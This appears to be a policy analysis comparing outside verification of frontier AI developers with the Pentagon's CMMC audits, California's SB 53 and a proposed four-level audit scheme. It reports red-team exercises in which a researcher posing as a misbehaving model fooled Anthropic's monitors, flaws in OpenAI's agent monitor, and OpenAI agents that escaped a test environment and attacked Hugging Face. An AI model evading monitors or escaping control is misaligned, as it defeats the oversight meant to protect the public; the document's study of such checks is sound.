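In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's February risk report, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed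 up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In August, Anthropic did estimate the speed-up, so METR's criticism may have improved the next report. These exchanges are fairly good evidence that a reviewer can get a developer to argue its case better, but they don't show that Anthropic handled a model differently as a result.

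The terms varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

Even when METR tests models itself, it relies on information from the developer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own tests with information from the company, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR did both reviews under an unpaid agreement.

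| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | The model, plus information from the company | Could edit METR's draft, but METR approved the final wording |
| Review of the August section on misalignment | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, and redacted nothing |
| Review of the August section on automated R&D | The private report and other internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this |
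| Assessment of research acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic also writes the rules for future reviews. Its current policy covers how to select external reviewers, when they carry out reviews, and what access they get. A company that can choose its reviewer may choose a lenient one, but there is little sign that Anthropic did so with METR, which has published criticism of the company.

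### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's case differs because the outside reviewer was a government body and OpenAI had given its own model the worst rating on the scale, confirming in September that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

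The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, which suggests that the test can distinguish weaker models from stronger ones. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

An attack on a real company would be harder. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. These advantages matter less for the rating, because OpenAI had claimed only that Astra could break into well-protected systems if it had the right tools and access. The result supports that claim well, though it comes from one simulated network.

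The institute publishes its own findings and is funded by the British government, not OpenAI. It still needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the models with their safeguards off, which an outsider could hardly arrange alone. Because the safeguards were off, the test provides no evidence on whether OpenAI had made Astra safe enough to deploy, as the rating requires.

The test also came three months after the rating, so the test cannot have caused the rating. Their agreement is not very surprising, since a developer has little reason to overrate the danger of its own model. Outside testing is more likely to expose an error when a developer has rated a model just below a threshold.

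### Checks on safeguards inside companies

A few outsiders have examined safeguards in use inside a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and the risk of those agents acting against the company. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, so heavy redaction is not inevitable.

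As part of METR's work with Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

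METR and Redwood Research carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting the live system, but METR has not verified this.

These exercises resemble the Pentagon's High assessments, in which assessors ask for proof that a safeguard works, but they are not audits of whether a developer followed its framework. The METR researcher learned how easily someone could fool Anthropic's monitors, but not whether Anthropic had run every evaluation on time or published every report it owed. No developer appears to have published an outside audit of that kind, although it would require less scientific judgment than estimating the pace of AI research. An auditor could settle the dispute over Anthropic's risk discussion of Mythos Preview, for instance, mainly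 by checking when each partner got access and when staff first judged the added risk significant.

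## How the Pentagon tried to verify contractors' scores

The Pentagon planned to make outside audits routine for its contractors, but suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before most of the audits were due to become compulsory. The programme, CMMC, is the closest thing to a trial of adding verification to a self-assessed scheme. It stopped too early to show whether certified companies suffer fewer intrusions, but it produced much evidence about what verification costs and why companies resist it.

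### A score on file

Until 2020, a contractor promised to meet SP 800-171 simply by submitting an offer. The rules set no enforceable deadline for adding missing safeguards and required no check before the Pentagon awarded the contract. The Department of Defense (2020) then issued an interim rule that required a score. The score could come from the contractor's own Basic assessment, in which the Pentagon has low confidence, or from a government assessment at Medium or High confidence.

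Before awarding a contract, officials had to confirm that the company had a score on file that was no more than three years old, but the score did not have to be good. A company could report −100 and still pass, so the Pentagon learned which contractors rated their own security as weak, but the rule did not exclude them.

The department said it could not inspect about 220,000 contractors on site every three years. By the time the Department of Defense (2024) issued the final rule establishing CMMC, its assessment centre had assessed 357 organisations, including the largest contractors. If it did all of this after the interim rule took effect in November 2020, it completed about 90 assessments a year. CMMC was supposed to add capacity by using private assessors.

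### The three levels

The first version of CMMC had five levels and would have required nearly every contractor to hold a certificate from a private assessor. After receiving about 750 public comments, the Pentagon reduced the levels to three in November 2021 and let many companies continue to assess themselves. The requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025.

| Level | Information covered | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
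|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Sensitive unclassified information unrelated to defence | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, certified | Sensitive unclassified defence information | 110 | A private assessor | Every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive unclassified information on critical programmes | 134 | The Pentagon's assessment centre | Every three years |

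Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against skilled and persistent attackers, and a company must have a Level 2 certificate before it can apply for Level 3.

Unlike the 2020 rule, CMMC has a pass mark. At Level 2, a company needs at least 88 points out of 110, or 80 per cent. It may leave only certain requirements unmet, and it must meet those and confirm this in a second assessment within 180 days. Contractors in CyberSheath's 2026 survey gave themselves an average score of 51, which is below the pass mark.

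At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. At Level 2, its status lapses without this affirmation. A company that learns its score is wrong, as MORSECORP did, must therefore correct it within a year or make a new false statement.

### What certification costs

The Pentagon estimates that one assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, according to GAO. For a small company seeking its first Level 2 certificate, the Pentagon put the total at about $102,000, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. About $31,000 of this would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own time and expense in preparing evidence and taking part in the assessment.

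The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small firms, estimates a much higher total cost of up to about $594,000. The figures differ largely because the Pentagon assumed that companies already had the safeguards in place. The Department of Defense's *CMMC FAQs* explain that the cost of meeting existing contract requirements does not count as a cost of CMMC. On the SBA's figure, the assessor's fee would be about 5 per cent of the total.

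CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of an assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. Contractors already had to meet the standard, so the larger cost is not strictly a cost of CMMC. But a company that had ignored the requirements would still have faced a bill of several hundred thousand dollars because of CMMC, since nobody had made it spend that money before. The complaint about cost is therefore partly evidence that many contractors had not done what their contracts required.

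Some of the cost was harder to justify. Large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that held no sensitive information, in case they might receive some later. A company seeking its first defence contract might also have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it could bid, while established contractors could spread these costs over existing work.

### Too few assessors

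In December 2025, 92 private organisations were authorised to assess contractors, with 633 certified assessors available to them. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that the number of organisations had risen to 103 by May 2026.

Whether this was enough depends on how many companies needed a certificate. The Pentagon's 2024 rule gives a figure of 8,350 for medium and large companies, but small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry. Host quotes the head of an IT company who put the total at 100,000 and thought about 1 per cent had been certified. If 100,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, the 92 organisations would have to complete about 33,000 a year, which is about 360 each, or roughly one a day. If only the 8,350 needed one, each organisation would have to complete about 30 a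 year.

GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not assessed the risk of a shortage of assessors or documented how it would deal with one. Officials told GAO that such factors were beyond their control and that they had not known they needed to document them. They planned to waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not increase the number of assessors and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

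The supply of private assessors also depended on the government centre whose limited capacity had led the Pentagon to use them. Each assessment organisation must first pass a Level 2 assessment by the centre. In December 2025, 14 candidates were waiting for that assessment, and another 14 had passed but were not yet authorised.

Speeding up this process would also have been risky. In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had authorised assessment organisations without properly checking that they met its requirements. A certificate from an unqualified assessor could be worse than an honest self-assessment, because officials would trust it more.

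Contractors also choose and pay their own assessors, which creates a conflict of interest. An assessor known to be strict could lose clients to a more lenient one. The little evidence available suggests that assessors were not simply selling certificates, because over a third of the reviewed companies in CyberSheath's survey failed at first.

### The July 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have made private assessments a condition of many contracts from 10 November. According to the official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" continued. The government's Level 3 assessments also stopped, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the government's remaining role is closer to spot checks.

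Officials attributed the pause mainly to the cost to small companies. Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons and equipment, spoke of "paralyzing costs", and the department said CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of the defence industry. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department also cited the shortage of assessors. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a memo in which the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the industry quickly.

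The Pentagon set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days and asked companies for comments. On 3 September, before the review was due to end, it told contracting officers to remove private assessments from current solicitations and contracts, MeriTalk reported.

The request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses. Davies said that over half supported the pause and some degree of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is weak evidence about contractors in general, because the companies facing the largest bills had the most reason to reply. The Pentagon also asked contractors whether self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to the version of the request published by the SBA Office of Advocacy.

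Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time, when threats change constantly, and for ignoring the equipment that runs production lines. Both criticisms have merit. A company can let its defences weaken soon after an assessor leaves. But suspending outside assessments does not solve this problem, because contractors also carry out Level 2 self-assessments only once every three years. The Pentagon could add factory equipment to the standard while still checking whether companies meet the existing requirements.

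Critics of the suspension included Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, who argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, the accreditation body that oversees the assessors, defended private assessment in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, while supporting less duplicate paperwork and more consistent interpretation of the rules. It has an obvious interest in the programme's survival. CSIS, which has no such stake, points out that stolen weapons data does the same damage to national security whether it comes from a large company or a small one.

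In October, reporting on the responses weakened the official explanation. *CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes Federal News Network's account of internal summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some complained about the cost of private assessments, but much of the cost respondents described was for the security itself, which their contracts still require.

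Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information and a clearer definition of which systems need protection. Other options were to give credit for work done under other security frameworks, change the deadlines for fixing gaps, and restart the second phase with a narrower scope. The Pentagon had not approved any of them by the end of October.

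Better marking looks the most promising of these steps, because it would cut costs without weakening verification. A supplier that knows it holds no sensitive information doesn't need Level 2. A narrower restart would also ease the shortage of assessors, although the Pentagon would have to decide which companies' self-assessments it could safely trust.

### The False Claims Act

With private assessments suspended, the main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act, under which MORSECORP and LOGZONE settled. A company can be liable without intending fraud, because the Act defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard for the truth. An executive who signs an affirmation without asking whether it is accurate is therefore taking a risk.

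A company can also be liable under the False Claims Act without anyone having broken into its network. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSECORP and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation as evidence that liability attaches to the false certification itself. This makes the Act useful for a risk that rarely materialises, because prosecutors can act on the false statement without waiting for the harm.

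Ramish and Prince, lawyers at Haynes Boone, argue that the suspension may increase this legal risk, because contractors must still affirm their Level 2 status to win contracts. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* makes a similar argument and adds that the Justice Department is still pursuing such cases. Both firms advise contractors and benefit if their clients worry, but their reasoning is sound.

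The suspension may also have increased the temptation to lie, because the Pentagon removed the private assessors but kept CMMC's pass mark. Under the 2020 rule, a company with a true score of 51 could report it and remain eligible. Where a contract now requires Level 2, the same company has to improve, give up the contract or falsely claim a score of at least 88, which an outside assessor is unlikely to check.

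Whether the Act deters such a company depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught. If the company cares only about money, lying stops paying when

chance of getting caught > money saved ÷ penalty

If meeting the requirements cost $500,000 and the penalty for lying were $4.6 million, as it was for MORSECORP, lying would cost more on average than complying once the chance of getting caught exceeded about 11 per cent. With LOGZONE's penalty of $507,144, the chance would have to exceed about 99 per cent. Even if LOGZONE had paid three times the value of its contracts, the threshold would be about 24 per cent. Legal fees and lost business would lower all these thresholds, and most executives presumably have reasons other than money not to commit fraud. But the comparison suggests that the Act is a much weaker deterrent for companies with small contracts.

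### Comparing the three methods

| | Routine certification | Selective government inspection | Liability for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company in the required group | 357 organisations by the time of the 2024 rule | Every company that submits a score, but only if someone detects the falsehood |
| Cost | About $102,000 for a small company's first certificate | Shared by the government and the few companies inspected | Little for honest companies, high for those caught |
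| Independence | Private assessor chosen and paid by the company | Government staff | Prosecutors and courts, often relying on an insider |
| Speed | Before the contract, then every three years | Usually three to six months to schedule | More than four years in the two settled cases |

Of the three methods, only routine certification would catch an honest mistake at an ordinary company before the company received sensitive data. A company that has misunderstood a requirement will not report itself, and a whistleblower is unlikely to come forward if nobody there knows that the score is wrong. But certification is also by far the most expensive method. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that the original version of CMMC would cost about $6.5 billion a year, compared with about $16 million for the system of Basic, Medium and High assessments. These figures do not show which system was more efficient,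 because the two involved very different amounts of checking, and the later version of CMMC was smaller. The difference in cost does help explain why the Pentagon kept the cheaper system and suspended the original CMMC.

Government inspectors are more independent than private assessors because they don't need the contractor's business. They can also concentrate on the companies that matter most, and the Pentagon's centre chooses which to inspect partly by how critical their programmes are and what threats they face. But a company making minor parts can then guess that inspectors will probably never visit. If some inspections were random, no company could rule out a visit.

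Liability is the slowest method, and hackers could steal a company's unprotected data long before a case ended. Companies are also held liable for false statements rather than for poor security, so a company that admits its weaknesses faces less legal risk than one that hides them.

The methods work better together. In LOGZONE's case, a government assessment probably supplied the evidence for the legal claim. On the assumptions used above, a company facing a penalty of $4.6 million would need about an 11 per cent chance of getting caught to be deterred. To create that chance over three years through random inspections alone, the Pentagon would have to inspect about 300 of the 8,350 medium and large companies a year, roughly three times its earlier pace. That seems achievable, and it would cost far less than certifying all of them.

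Inspecting only some companies would work less well for small contractors. If the likely penalty for lying is about as large as the cost of compliance, the government would have to inspect almost every company to make lying unprofitable, which would amount to running its own certification programme. Routine certification is therefore most useful for small contracts, but the companies that hold them are also the least able to pay for it.

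## What checks frontier developers face and what adequate verification would take

Defence contractors had to meet a standard that NIST wrote, and their customer could demand to see their networks. Frontier AI developers now face binding rules too, but American state law mostly holds each company to a document it wrote itself.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places the main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion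 in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

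A company breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about these risks, or does not follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

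SB 53 doesn't give any agency the right to inspect a developer, and no developer has to hire an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive texts, includes an earlier version that required a yearly independent audit, from 2030, of whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. Legislators removed that requirement. A California State Assembly analysis lists other concessions: legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

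The narrower definition mattered within months. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation.

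At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and in mid-November it sued. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) highlights the allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

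According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. But if both counts cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the cases, and the larger figure emerged only through a legal investigation.

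In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027, so no one has had to comply with it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

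New York's law differs from California's mainly in who oversees developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules through a new office. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's Attorney General can also enforce some of the duties. A regulator with its own staff and rulemaking power could eventually ask for much better evidence than California receives. However, the amendments removed the Attorney General's access to developers' unredacted safety protocols, which the original act would have granted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

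The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework and a report on each model, and to send both to the European Commission's AI Office. They must publish summaries where needed to manage the risks. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

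| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework, and risk summaries at each release | The same | Summaries where needed |
| Main breaches | Missing reports, false statements, not following the framework | Missing reports and false statements, among others | Not meeting the Act's duties |
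| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to inspect | None in the law | Depends partly on rules the new office writes | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |

For a large company, these penalties differ greatly in size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be nearly $600 million. By December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to say how firmly it will use it.

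The state laws may also not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### Who writes the standard

Unlike a purely voluntary scheme, California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework. But the law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject without setting a minimum for what the approach must achieve. A developer could write that it consults outside experts where appropriate, consult nobody, and still comply. Legislators had considered a firmer earlier version, which required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

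A developer can also change the standard by weakening its framework. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. The publication requirement would at least have exposed the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 without giving reasons.

Companies have a reason to promise less when their promises are legally enforceable. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and the detailed commitments remain in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The more informative document is therefore harder to enforce. Anthropic's motive is understandable, because its voluntary policy contains ambitious goals that the company might miss, and few lawyers would advise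 a client to turn a goal into a legal duty.

SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. The state could presumably sue if Anthropic announced that it had completed an evaluation when it had not. Its case would be much weaker if Anthropic had only said that it intended to do the evaluation. The SolarWinds ruling similarly distinguished general statements from specific ones.

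The EU's Code goes further, because independent experts drafted it and every signatory must address the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories still define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable.

Gallagher would take the job of writing standards away from the companies. She points to American accounting, where a non-profit board writes the rules for companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose view she discusses, sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength, because he thinks the technology changes too quickly for officials to know the best methods.

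Ball is probably right about methods, but a regulator could require specific commitments without choosing their content. It could require each company's framework to include its own maximum interval between evaluations, the name of the person who can stop a release, and the company's own limit on how often attacks on a safeguard may succeed. The frameworks would be easier to compare and much easier to audit, and a company that chose a very lax figure would have to do so in public.

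### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for checking developers. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute set up to develop such audits, and the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, GovAI and SaferAI.

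Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model with far more access. It may change a filter right after the audit. Its product may be secure while the computers that store its model weights are not. The July attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, since it came from experimental models that no customer could use.

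The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
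| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

At AAL-1, auditors test one AI system through the same kind of connection customers use. They can try several versions and turn off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also read some internal documents and interview key staff, but mostly accept what the company tells them. They could find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out or an obvious hole in a safeguard, but could not tell whether staff follow the written procedures. METR did roughly this kind of work in its ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

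At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and its full argument that a model is safe. They repeat some of the company's evaluations, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. This could expose sloppy work, selective reporting of favourable results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. An AAL-2 audit might well have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but only if the auditors had happened to sample the affected traffic. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which was long enough for an AAL-2 audit, and its work included interviews. But METR was measuring the pace of research, not checking compliance, and Anthropic controlled what METR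 saw.

AAL-3 auditors stay for years, have full access to every model, and can examine any system or decision. They monitor major training runs and releases in real time and check computing records for undisclosed training. They would catch most attempts to hide something. California alleges that OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and auditors with live access to its logs might have noticed them.

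At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test the computing hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

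They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That order seems right, because the inspector general's checks of contractors' networks were closer to AAL-2, and those checks exposed rules that staff ignored.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

A narrower check would cover only whether a company did what its framework says. The audit clause in the early version of SB 53 would have required this. The reviewer would turn the framework into a list of commitments and ask for a record that each one was met, such as the date of an evaluation, the signature on a release decision, or the day a partner first got access. Such a review needs little scientific expertise and could start now.

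It would also show which commitments nobody can check. If a reviewer has to report that 15 of a framework's 40 promises are too vague to assess, the company will find it harder to present the framework as a set of firm limits. Without such reporting, companies could pass a compliance review more easily by keeping their commitments vague. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal framework because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

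Internal audit is cheaper still. Banks have teams that check the work of other departments and report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. A similar team at an AI developer could work all year and see trade secrets without exposing them to outsiders. It would be well placed to notice a filter that had stopped covering part of the traffic. Yet SaferAI gave no marks for internal audit to seven of the twelve frameworks it scored.

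An internal finding is of little use if managers can withhold or ignore it. MORSECORP paid for an honest assessment and then left its old score in place for months. A developer's internal auditors would need a way to report serious findings to someone other than management. SB 53 provides something similar for individual employees. It requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and normally to share the reports with their directors every quarter.

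### Objections to audits

**Secrecy.** Auditors would see material that competitors and foreign governments want to steal. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some of them see the most sensitive material. Companies already take such precautions when a potential buyer inspects their books. The public could get a summary while the board, and sometimes a regulator, read the full report. These measures protect fairly well against leaks but do less for public trust, because readers still have to accept conclusions whose evidence they can't see. A regulator with the full report would help, since it could notice if the summary was more flattering.

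At the lower estimate of $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all twelve developers with frameworks would cost about $12 million. One audit would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, and 0.005 per cent for Anthropic if its revenue is $20 billion. A first CMMC certificate, at $102,000, would cost a contractor earning $1 million or less at least a tenth of its annual revenue. Cost was a serious objection to CMMC but is a weak one to auditing the largest AI developers. Delay could matter more to them if an audit held up a release while a competitor went ahead.

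**There are too few auditors.** A dozen companies need far fewer auditors than the defence industry did, but the work is harder. Many of the people who could do it work for the developers or depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a lead auditor who hires specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. Accreditation needs to be careful as well as fast, as the Pentagon's lapses in authorising assessors showed.

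Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them, as they did under CMMC. The proposal includes public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. But only at AAL-3 and above does it require someone other than the audited company to pay, so the conflict would remain at AAL-2, the level it recommends for the leading developers in the near term. Funding audits through a levy on large developers, with a regulator assigning the auditors, would remove much of the conflict and could start without new technology.

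Audits can give false reassurance, because people may read "audited" as "safe". Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level (AAL) and assumptions, and that a finding lapse when those assumptions stop being true. This is sensible, but a company's press release is unlikely to explain the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-3. The risk is greatest where auditors check a company only against its own standard. They should at least be free to choose their own tests, as the proposal recommends, and to criticise the standard itself.

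### Which lessons from cybersecurity carry over

Outsiders with access discover failures that self-assessments miss. This finding transfers best to frontier AI because it doesn't depend on the technology. Anthropic's classifier gap was much like the gaps left by contractors who applied safeguards to only part of their networks.

Inspection is also more practical for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A regulator could visit each one several times a year, so no company could expect to be left out, whereas the Pentagon had too many contractors to visit them all.

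Lawsuits may work less well against frontier developers than they did against contractors. SB 53 caps penalties at a fixed amount and does not reward whistleblowers as the False Claims Act does. The lack of a reward is significant because a whistleblower began the MORSECORP case. SB 53's special protections against retaliation cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, although a general California law protects other employees who report violations.

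The statistical methods do not transfer to frontier AI developers. Suppose six developers had audits and six did not, and that audits cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 20 to 10 per cent. Even so, the audited group would have at least as many failures as the unaudited group in about 48 per cent of years. Regulators will therefore have to judge developers by their safeguards and their response to smaller incidents.

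A three-year certificate would be nearly useless because Anthropic introduced at least five new models between February and November 2026, and each could have had abilities or flaws that the previous audit did not cover. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine models when the company releases them or something goes wrong, and use software to monitor filters and settings continuously.

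Even that software would need testing. CyberScoop reports that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. An auditor who only confirmed that a monitor was running would not learn whether a capable model could fool it.

Finally, frontier developers have no common list of requirements like the one for contractors. Until someone writes one, auditors can check whether each company kept its promises but will find it hard to judge which company is safer.

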